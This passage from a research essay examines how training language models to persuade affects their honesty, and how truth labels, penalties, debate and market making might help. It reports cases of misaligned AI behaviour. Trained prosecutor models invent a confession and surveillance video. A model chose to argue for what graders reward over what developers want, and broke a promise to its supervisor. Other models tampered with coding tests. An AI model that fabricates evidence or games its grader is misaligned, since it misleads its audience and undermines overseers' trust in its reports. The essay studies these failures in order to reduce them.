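The invented experiment gets a higher reward than the honest explanation under every formula. The honest explanation's reward is below the pair's average, so GRPO makes that explanation less likely, even though it moved the audience 40 points toward a fact.

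Mathematical solutions can also reach correct answers through false reasoning, and researchers have measured this using problems with known answers. Someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, so a reward for right answers gives full marks. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small Qwen model trained on such a reward. Some of its solutions contained confused working and then jumped to the right answer, which the researchers call a Miracle Step. When they made the model answer these problems without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model had probably memorised many of the answers and didn't need the working to reach them. Similarly, a persuader that already knows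 a fact only needs to find convincing words for it.

Mang and colleagues then trained a model with a marking scheme for each problem that covered the whole solution. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. In a set of competition problems, the share that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. It still got another 21.3% right only by unsound reasoning. But this experiment had no audience, so nothing rewarded the model for making a bad step sound convincing.

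### Prosecutors who invent evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* provides the most direct evidence on how persuasion training affects a model's honesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small models to prosecute trials, using Old Bailey records that Cheng and colleagues had turned into persuasion games. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence, so a checker can detect whether the prosecutor has made something up.

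The persuaders were Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model acted as the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three speeches. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The reward was the shift in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained each persuader for 100 steps and tested it on 100 held-out cases.

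After training, the average belief shift against the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one.

One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. The next speech cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met. The video could not have existed, because the records end in 1913.

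The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented. The juror's prompt, however, described all evidence the prosecutor revealed as true, so the juror had little reason to question the video. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well fabrication would work on a suspicious audience.

The trained models also fabricated substantially more than the untrained ones in two kinds of conversation they had not trained on, the house-selling task from Abdulhai and colleagues and a task where a nutritionist advises a patient. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in number.

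A language model acting as judge produced these counts. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. But those games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct. The students therefore never checked the judge on the models that fabricated most, although inventions like the surveillance video are hard to miscount.

Wei and colleagues also examined which of 42 tactics were associated with larger belief shifts across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't show how much any one fabrication moved the juror, but they suggest that the persuader could earn more reward in several ways and that the reward didn't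 favor the honest ones.

### Lying or failing to notice

The researchers call a fabricated claim deception if the model knows it has no support, and hallucination if the model fails to notice. To tell these apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models from all three stages whether each claim was true.

One example comes from the trial of Francis Smith, accused of murdering a man in Hammersmith in 1804 during a ghost scare. The model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to just before the model made the claim, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

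Fabrications from later in training were easier for any given model to recognise, so the models were inventing more obvious falsehoods. But given the same claims, later models were worse at recognising which were fabricated, and models at every stage were worse at this while playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from both deception and hallucination.

The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks. Every claim in the test was fabricated, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would seem to have lost its ability to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence. A prosecutor that gives the judge a false answer may also be staying consistent with its earlier argument, even if it can still detect the fabrication. Including real evidence in the test would address the first problem but not the second.

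### What the remedies achieved

The researchers added a training task to teach the models to recognise fabrications. In it, the model judged real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and its own earlier inventions. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per game as before. This suggests that the main problem was the incentive rather than an inability to recognise fabrications.

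Telling the models the rules had little effect. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt describing 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Adding fine-tuning on 614 clean games increased the reductions to 19.2% and 27.2% when the examples came from the model itself, and to 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Most of this improvement disappeared once training rewarded belief shift, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer forbidden tactics. In one assault case, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented a threatening letter in its speech that was nowhere in the evidence.

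Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic the judge found in a game and trained for 200 steps. The table shows the results for the smaller and larger models.

| Training with the penalty | Fewer forbidden tactics | Larger belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| No clean examples | 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

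Persuasion was much lower than after training on belief shift alone, which had increased it by about 76% and 132% in the two models. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini recovered some of the loss, apparently because they gave the models effective honest tactics to build on. Clean examples from the models themselves made little difference by the end. With the GPT-5.4-mini examples, both models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did. The pattern was similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

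Most of the improvement was in coercive tactics, such as announcing that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Fabrication and distortion were harder to remove. This may be partly because the formula counts kinds of tactic instead of individual offences. A prosecutor that invents one witness loses 0.3, and can then invent five more without further penalty. Fabrication also still increases the overall reward whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 points.

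### Whether a truth label would help

The prosecutor in these experiments earned a reward for convictions whether or not the defendant was guilty. Because the study had no truth condition, it shows how pressure to shift beliefs affects a persuader, not what the full scheme would do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) has the same limitation. It trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

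A gate would remove the reward for making a false claim convincing, but it would leave the reward on true claims unchanged. The important question is whether fabrication still increases the reward when the claim is true.

False arguments may help less when the conclusion is true, because there is usually plenty of real evidence for it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie, but only 4.5% of its supporting claims were plainly false when it argued against a theory, far fewer than when it argued for one. For the version without safeguards, the share was 11.8% when arguing against a theory and 26.5% when arguing for one. Instructing the standard model to be accurate did not detectably weaken its case against the theories, which were nearly always false. But nobody had trained these models to persuade, and the participants were unsure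 about the theories rather than stubborn. Accuracy has fallen under mild pressure to persuade, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political arguments.

Training could still reward fabrication when the audience is stubborn, because even plentiful real evidence may not include the piece that a particular listener demands. The juror in the theft case wanted a confession, which an honest prosecutor didn't have, even if the men were guilty. A persuader that can invent evidence can always supply what is missing. Under GRPO, fabrication doesn't need to work much better than honesty to be reinforced.

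Both expectations are reasonable, and no published experiment appears to have tested them. A test could use questions about stories the audience hasn't read and treat each story as the complete evidence. Old Bailey verdicts would make poor truth labels because courts make mistakes. The researchers would train one persuader on ungated belief shift and another on the gated reward, starting from the same model and using the same number of true claims. They would repeat this with neutral and stubborn audiences, and with answers that have a lot or only a little support in the story. The audience should not be told in its prompt that the evidence is real.

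Fabrications per conversation should be compared on true claims only, since a total across all claims could fall just because the gated persuader argued for fewer falsehoods. If the count stays near its starting level under the gated reward, plentiful evidence is enough to protect against fabrication. If it rises about as much as under the ungated reward, the label has not made the arguments more honest. The researchers could also delete the fabricated sentences from finished arguments and show both versions to fresh copies of the audience, which would directly measure how much the fabrications increased belief.

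### Checking every statement

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for that experiment could add a check on the premises. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty for each false statement. With a penalty of 0.30, the invented canoe experiment gets 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 under the gated reward, less than the 0.40 for explaining displacement. This fails if the audience is stubborn enough. If the honest argument raises the audience's belief in the conclusion from 10% to 30% and the invented one raises it from 10% to 90%, the honest argument gets 0.20 and the invented one gets 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

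Withholding the whole reward from any conversation that contains a false statement would stop the model from being rewarded for false arguments, but it requires a very accurate checker. The GPT-4o conversations that Costello and colleagues studied had roughly 13 concrete, checkable claims each. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, a conversation with 13 true claims has only about a 51% chance of passing. The persuader would learn to say less, even when a good argument needs detail.

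Research on making long answers more accurate has run into the same difficulty. The usual method splits a response into individual claims and checks each against retrieved documents. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model rewarded this way can raise its score by giving less detail, and that the checks are too slow to run during training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward based on the share of claims that are supported, plus bonuses for detail and relevance. That share suits encyclopedia-style answers better than persuasion, because a persuader could include one invented experiment among 19 accurate but trivial claims and still score 95%.

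*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a small constant, ε, for every claim, right or wrong. The model then gains on average by including any claim whose chance of being correct is above ε. At ε = 0.1, this includes claims that are 80% likely to be false. A trainer who wanted the persuader to be at least 90% sure of its evidence would have to set ε to 0.9.

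Preparing the checks in advance would save time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a checklist of facts and a separate model trained to judge truthfulness, which avoids document searches during training. A persuader's trainer could write an evidence list for each claim, like the ones in the Old Bailey games, but a true statement missing from the list would count as a fabrication.

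Even perfect checking of individual statements wouldn't show whether they support the conclusion. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracy theories. A persuader with a true conclusion could likewise persuade people with accurate but irrelevant facts. The marking schemes used by Mang and colleagues assess the reasoning between statements, but someone has to produce one for every problem.

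### Manipulating people into true beliefs

A false argument may harm its audience even if it leads them to believe something true. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rational persuasion as changing beliefs or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Both can have harmful results, which the paper calls outcome harms. Only manipulation also involves a process harm, because it undermines the person's own reasoning whatever they end up believing.

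On this view, the invented canoe experiment wrongs the listener even though the water really does fall. El-Sayed and colleagues allow that other moral considerations can outweigh this wrong, and few people would call a made-up fact about canoes a serious offence. Inventing the experiment also creates a practical problem, since a listener who finds out that it never happened has a reason to doubt a true conclusion.

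Many definitions of manipulation require an intention to manipulate, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems lack intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs in terms of how they are likely to affect people. This definition is more useful for training because a trainer can score a text without first deciding whether the model meant to mislead.

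*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. A trainer could build this test into the reward by showing a copy of the simulated audience, after the conversation, which statements the checker had rejected, and rewarding only the belief shift that remained. If the audience's belief returned to 20% on learning that there had been no experiment, the fabricated argument would receive no reward, while the displacement argument would still receive 0.40.

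The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw for tactics that involve no false statement. Anchoring, for example, uses a first piece of information as a reference point for later judgements. Wei and colleagues list it as a permitted tactic, and it was among the tactics associated with larger belief shifts. El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. A persuader could therefore avoid every penalty in the Old Bailey experiments and still be manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' standard.

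Omitting relevant facts is also a problem. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) imagines Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob and sincerely believes that her view is correct. She knows facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, but she deliberately withholds them because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob even though everything she says is true and even if her conclusion is right. Bob hasn't agreed to let her filter his evidence, and she has denied him the chance to weigh it himself. Her method also works only while he doesn't know about it.

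Anna could reply that every speaker has to choose which points to make. Breakey accepts this defence when time is short and the speaker puts the strongest points first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good answer to the broader excuse that some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door.

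Breakey makes an exception for open advocates such as lawyers and salespeople, whose listeners know to expect a one-sided case. The Old Bailey prosecutor qualifies because the juror is told in its prompt that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence. In the theft case, a model trained with the penalty and the GPT-5.4-mini examples moved the stubborn juror from 10% to 82% in two speeches without inventing a confession or video. Neither speech mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room of the house herself. The exception wouldn't cover a chatbot that people take for a neutral adviser. Its trainer could use the evidence list to penalize important omissions as well as inventions, though someone would have to decide which omissions were important.

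## What the model does with claims that have no label

People will mostly ask the trained model about claims that had no label in training. How it argues about them depends on the rule it learned from the labelled claims, where several quite different rules earn the same reward.

### Rules that fit the same rewards

Suppose every training label is correct and the persuader chooses which side of each question to argue. One model argues for whatever its own knowledge supports. Another predicts what the labellers would endorse and argues for that. A third argues for whichever side sounds more like mainstream reference material, such as a textbook. All three argue that the water in the canoe puzzle falls. If they explain it equally well, they get the same reward, so training can't favour one over the others until it reaches a claim on which they argue different sides.

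A fourth model argues equally hard for every claim the trainer assigns. The gated reward allows this, while the signed and scoring-rule rewards discourage it if enough of the training claims are false. But no reward formula can distinguish the other three models, because every formula uses only the label and the audience's beliefs.

The table shows how each rule would treat three unlabelled claims. The medical claim dates from the mid-1980s, when early evidence supported it but textbooks still blamed stress and stomach acid.

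| The persuader follows | Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers | The central bank will cut interest rates by June | The minimum wage should rise, because poverty would fall and few jobs would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | Argues for it once the evidence is strong enough | Argues only as far as its own forecast goes | Argues about poverty and jobs, and leaves the value judgement to the reader |
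| The labellers | Argues against it until the labellers change their minds | Argues for the outcome they expect | Takes their side on the whole claim |
| Reference material | Argues against it until the textbooks change | Repeats official projections | Takes the side that reads more like an official report |
| No rule about truth | Argues for the assigned side | Argues for the assigned side | Argues for the assigned side |

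The rules differ most on the ulcer claim. A persuader that follows labellers or textbooks would argue against this true claim, using the skill it gained from arguing for other true claims. On the forecast, following its own knowledge and following labellers might lead the persuader to argue the same way. If the trainer labels forecasts by what happened, the best guess about the label is also the best guess about the future. The first entry for the minimum wage is a best case, because labelling a whole claim never teaches the persuader to separate the claim's facts from its values. The first entry for the forecast also assumes a scoring-rule reward, since the signed reward would favour persuading people that the likelier outcome is certain.

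When some labels are wrong, a persuader gets more reward for predicting the labels than for arguing for what it knows. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong, the persuader can tell which, and every argument moves the audience 0.4 toward the side it supports. Under the signed reward, a persuader that argues for what it knows earns 90 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.4 = 32, while one that predicts the labels earns 100 × 0.4 = 40. Under the gated reward, they earn 36 and 40. So besides learning the particular mistakes in the labels, the persuader can learn a general habit of predicting what a labeller would think, which it would also apply to claims that nobody has labelled.

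A preference for textbook-sounding claims can grow even if all the labels are right. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such side effects with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

Suppose half of the persuader's attempts sound like a textbook and get an average reward of 0.40, while the rest sound conversational and get 0.30. If reward is treated as fitness, the covariance between textbook style and fitness is 0.025 and the average fitness is 0.35. Dividing the covariance by the average gives the change in one generation, so the share of textbook-style attempts rises from 50% to about 57%. In the paper's toy experiment with GRPO, a trait that was not in the reward formula became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less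 common when the correlation was negative. Most true claims in a training set agree with textbooks, so a preference for textbook conclusions could spread in the same way as the textbook tone.

### Learning something better than the labels

Models can also become more accurate than the labels they are trained on, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on the answers of much weaker ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, although it was trained only to fit the weaker model's answers. One plausible explanation is that the strong model already knew how to do the task, and the weak answers only had to show it which task that was. Truth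 labels might work the same way for a persuader that already has a good idea of what is true, by showing it that the task is to argue for true claims.

According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the parts of its supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The paper's proofs concern simplified mathematical students, but the same could happen in a large language model trained to persuade. Such a model can easily represent a fact-checker's political leaning or a layperson's intuition about floating objects, so it might keep these biases and filter out random slips. The filtering can also change which supervisor is best, so a trainer can't choose between two sources of labels by their accuracy alone.

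*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident wrong labels do the most damage when test questions differ from training questions. Unlabelled claims will often differ from labelled ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could help a persuader that was unsure about the biased claims, but one that had learned the bias thoroughly would be confident about those claims too.

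Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on correct labels for easy questions in the hope that it will apply the same standard to hard ones. It had some early successes. Detectors trained to tell true from false using a model's internal activations on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. A method that used no labels and looked for mutually consistent answers matched training on correct labels when the training sets were small.

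Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the tests behind these results were too easy because truth was the most salient feature of the statements. They built harder tests, one of which used comments from PolitiFact's website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Another test mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements. A good method would give confident scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political statements, but no method did this reliably. Combining several methods only partly helped.

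The methods in these experiments got a verdict from the model's activations or its next-word probabilities, and none of the experiments trained a model to persuade. But a model that persuades also has to reach a verdict before it chooses a side, and in many public controversies, a claim's political leaning is likely to stand out more than its truth.

Two training experiments are more encouraging. The LACIE speaker was trained only on trivia, yet it also became more truthful about common misconceptions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a model honesty, epistemic humility, openness to correction and other good traits in realistic conversations about health, science, law and education. On over 80% of more than 50 separate alignment tests, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of computation. Good habits can evidently spread well beyond their training data. However,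 OpenAI trained those habits directly, whereas training with truth labels rewards only movement toward the right conclusion.

### Dishonesty that spreads

Training a model on wrong answers in one field can also make it less honest in others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned open models on wrong answers from a single field, such as insecure code, mistaken maths or bad medical advice, then tested their honesty in other areas. One of the tests, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. In one example, a model told customers that a product was healthy even though it had information about harmful substances in the product.

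On the factual part of MASK, Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 after training on wrong maths answers and from 55.1 to 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. Even adding bad medical answers equal in number to 1% of the ordinary training data lowered the honesty score by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama.

When a persuader recognises that a label is wrong, it earns a reward for arguing for something it knows is false. Popular question sets have label error rates well above 1%. If dishonesty spreads from these claims, the persuader could become less honest about unlabelled ones, even where no labeller has an opinion for it to imitate.

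The effect might not be as large here. Bad medical advice is dangerous as well as false, while a wrong trivia answer is usually harmless. Hu and colleagues also trained their models to imitate wrong answers, and reinforcement learning may work differently. Honesty didn't always fall in their tests either. Training on wrong maths raised it on the disinformation part of MASK. On DeceptionBench, Llama was deceptive 21.1% of the time after training with 5% bad answers and 25.7% after training with none.

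### Arguing for what gets labelled true

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In persuasion training, the developers want the model to argue for the truth, but the grader rewards it for persuading people of whatever is labelled "true". A reward-seeking persuader would therefore argue for what it expects the labellers to call true, even when that differs from the truth.

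*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a model follows its grader or its developers. These models are hard to distinguish when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the model believe that its grader and developers disagreed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

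Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The models came from early and late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
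|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was far more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. In one case, the late model recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and broke the promise. The equivalent for a model trained to persuade would be to notice that the fact-checkers are wrong about a claim and argue for their position anyway.

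The researchers also gave the grader and other authorities opposite preferences on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little.

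Reinforcement learning may not generally cause this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. OpenAI's run probably involved much more reinforcement learning, so both results could be right.

Rewards that a model can cheat seem to make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that had learned to tamper with tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. When choosing between two ways of writing Python, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Setting the labels in advance removes one way this can happen, but a persuader can still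 exploit its audience.

More varied training, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong rule, can favour reward-seeking. In a run of 1,000 episodes about buoyancy, the persuader can learn a lot about buoyancy. If the episodes cover 100 topics instead, it gets only ten on each, too few to learn much about any of them. But it can still use all 1,000 to practise a skill that works on every topic, such as guessing what a labeller thinks.

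*Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this process. In each attempt, the language model either reasons about the reward or uses a skill specific to the task, and either approach can become perfect with practice. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to overtake the task-specific skill. Adding environments helps reward-seeking as long as the skill of pleasing a grader transfers well between them. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to dominate. The toy model makes strong assumptions, for instance that practicing the task-specific skill does not improve reward-seeking.

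*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) puts such arguments into a more general mathematical framework, which the researchers tested on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in varied environments should weaken narrow tricks, such as always defending the intuitive answer. It should not determine whether the model argues for what it believes is true or for what it expects the labellers to mark as true, because both strategies work across environments. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers want, so more varied training data may give the trainer nothing to penalise. The two strategies earn different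 rewards only where the labels are wrong, and there following the labellers earns more. Better labels would at least remove that advantage.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that such motivations will arise, partly because trainers have techniques that let well-intentioned behaviour earn close to the maximum reward. If nearly all of a persuader's labels are correct, honest argument would already earn close to that maximum.

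### How to tell the rules apart

A trainer could label only claims that were settled before a certain date and test the persuader on claims settled afterwards. The underlying language model's training data must also end before that date, or it may include the outcomes. An average over all the later claims would hide the difference between a persuader that follows the truth and one that follows textbooks, because the old consensus is usually right. If it was right about 900 of 1,000 claims, a persuader that follows textbooks would argue for the truth 90% of the time. The 100 claims on which the consensus was wrong therefore need a separate score.

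The trainer should also run each of those conversations twice, with and without the new evidence in the persuader's prompt. Without the evidence, even a persuader that follows its own knowledge would probably support the old consensus. That persuader should change its position when the evidence is in its prompt, while one that follows reference material should be slower to do so.

Another test uses questions that the model answers correctly when asked directly, but whose official answer is wrong. Audits of question sets can supply them. The trainer keeps these questions out of training, then lets the trained model choose which side to argue. It will argue for the right answer if it follows its own knowledge, and for the official one if it has learned to think like the labellers. With 200 questions, the share on which it argues for the wrong answer has a margin of error of at most about 7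 percentage points. A copy of the model without the persuasion training should take the same test, in case the model had already memorised the published answers.

Random labelling errors are no use for this, because even a perfect imitator of the labellers couldn't predict them. The errors need a pattern that the persuader could have learned in training, such as a tendency to accept intuitive but wrong answers to physics puzzles.

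Holding out a whole domain, such as medicine, from training and then testing on it shows whether the persuader has learned anything that isn't tied to particular topics. It doesn't show whether the persuader follows the truth or its labels, since a good imitator of fact-checkers would do well in medicine too. The two tests are more informative together, because a persuader that learned from physics labels that favour intuition and then defends intuitive mistakes in medicine has learned something general about its labellers.

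The invented documents of Højmark and colleagues could also be adapted to test whether the persuader follows the labellers. One copy of the persuader would read that labellers always side with one of two fictional research institutes, and another copy would read that they always side with the other. Each copy might reasonably conclude that the institute the labellers favour is more reliable. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in their early experiments, where models that learned one authority's preference assumed that other authorities shared it. The documents would therefore also have to say that the rival institute's findings hold up better. If the persuader still argued for the favoured institute's findings, it would be following the labellers. Putting all this in the prompt would be simpler but less reliable, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and answered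 accordingly.

### Using an opponent instead of a label

Debate offers a reward for claims that nobody can label. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides how likely each answer is to be true. If the judge gives a claim a final probability of b, the model arguing for it could receive a reward of b and its opponent 1 − b. Considered alone, each model is undergoing ungated persuasion training. The opponent provides the protection, because it earns more by exposing a false argument than by letting it pass.

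*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Reading the debaters' arguments raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate. The debaters' weights never changed, so this was selection rather than training.

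In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and judge models answered questions more accurately as a result. Accuracy did not improve in this way when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. This comparison is the best evidence that an opponent can partly substitute for a label, at least for questions about a story the judge can't see.

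In *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, Reedi asks whether optimising debaters for persuasion might work better than optimising them for truth. Reedi evolved the models' prompts without changing their weights. The 35 starting prompts covered seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, the method discarded the worse half of the prompts in nearly every style, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. The persuasion version rewarded a prompt for convincing the judge, while the truth version rewarded both opposing debaters if the judge chose the correct answer.

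Prompts optimised for truth usually lost more accuracy on new questions than prompts optimised for persuasion, which had the better result in 10 of 12 comparisons. The difference was largest for the smallest model with three training questions, where accuracy fell by 11.67 points from training to test with the truth prompts and rose by 2.27 points with the persuasion prompts.

The small gap is weaker support for persuasion than it seems, because the persuasion version never used the correct answers to its training questions and so could hardly overfit to them. With 100 training questions, all the gaps were below 3 points, and somebody with thousands of labelled claims would be closer to that case.

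Reedi also found that prompts that won more debates led the judge to the right answer more often on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 for the smallest model. That figure is probably inflated because it covers all seven styles, one of which Reedi bred to be inept. In another run with the same model, rational arguments did best early on, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations, so a longer run might have produced results less favorable to the truth.

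### Where debate has not helped

In two early studies published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that single-turn and two-turn debates written by people did not help human judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Khan and colleagues got more positive results on similar questions with language models that could argue for longer and mark exact quotations from the story, which software then verified.

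Whether debate helps also depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. On tasks with no hidden text, such as maths and logic problems, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The judge already has all the information on these tasks, and a second model's arguments can mislead as well as help.

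Most public controversies differ from both tasks. The evidence is outside the conversation, as it is for a hidden story, but it isn't in a single document that software can search for quotations. The judge, like the verifier in a prover-verifier game, would need sources that the debaters don't control.

Debate also trains the wrong habit for a persuader that will later work alone. When the trainer assigns the sides, each model learns to argue equally hard for true and false claims, and the judge gets closer to the truth only because an opponent answers. Without that opponent, the model is an ungated persuader. Letting the debaters choose their sides could reduce this problem, but they may then agree on a wrong answer.

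A safer use of debate is to produce the missing labels. The trainer would run debates on unlabelled claims, treat the judge's verdicts as truth labels and train a separate persuader on them. If judges are right 88% of the time and their errors are random, the signed reward keeps 76% of its usual strength, by the earlier formula 1 − 2e. If they are right 76% of the time, it keeps 52%. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because judges would mostly misjudge claims where the false side is easy to argue.

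### Market making and the adversary's coin

*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes Hubinger's market-making proposal, which also uses an adversary instead of labels. A market model predicts a human's final answer, and the adversary generates arguments to change that prediction. The two take turns for a fixed number of rounds. The human then reads all the adversary's arguments and gives an answer, and developers train the market model on that answer. After training, they discard the adversary and use the market model to answer questions.

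If the market model's prediction stops changing, no argument the adversary can find would change the human's mind. The hope is that training settles at this point, but the adversary gets no reward there and can do better by randomising.

Suppose there is one round and the adversary has two arguments about a claim. A human who reads the first ends up 90% confident, and one who reads the second ends up 30% confident. If the adversary always uses the first, the market model learns to predict 90% from the start, and the argument doesn't change its prediction. If the adversary chooses by tossing a coin, the model's best opening prediction is 60%. Either argument then moves the prediction by 30 points, so the adversary earns 30 points every time. In neither case does the opening prediction converge to what the human would think after reading both arguments.

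With two rounds, the human could read both arguments, and the coin would no longer matter. But most disputed questions have more arguments than there are rounds, so the adversary can keep randomising which ones the human sees. The human could limit this by always giving the answer they expect to reach after hearing every argument, though few people could do that reliably. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since proposed market making as a framework for groups of language models.

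Even if the market model settled, a trainer who used its predictions as labels would reward the persuader for moving people toward what they would believe after a long argument. That belief could well have been correct for the ulcer claim in the 1980s, since the evidence was already available to anyone willing to go through it. But no amount of argument before June would show whether the interest-rate forecast was right.

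## Whether the trained skill can be used for false claims, and how to measure it

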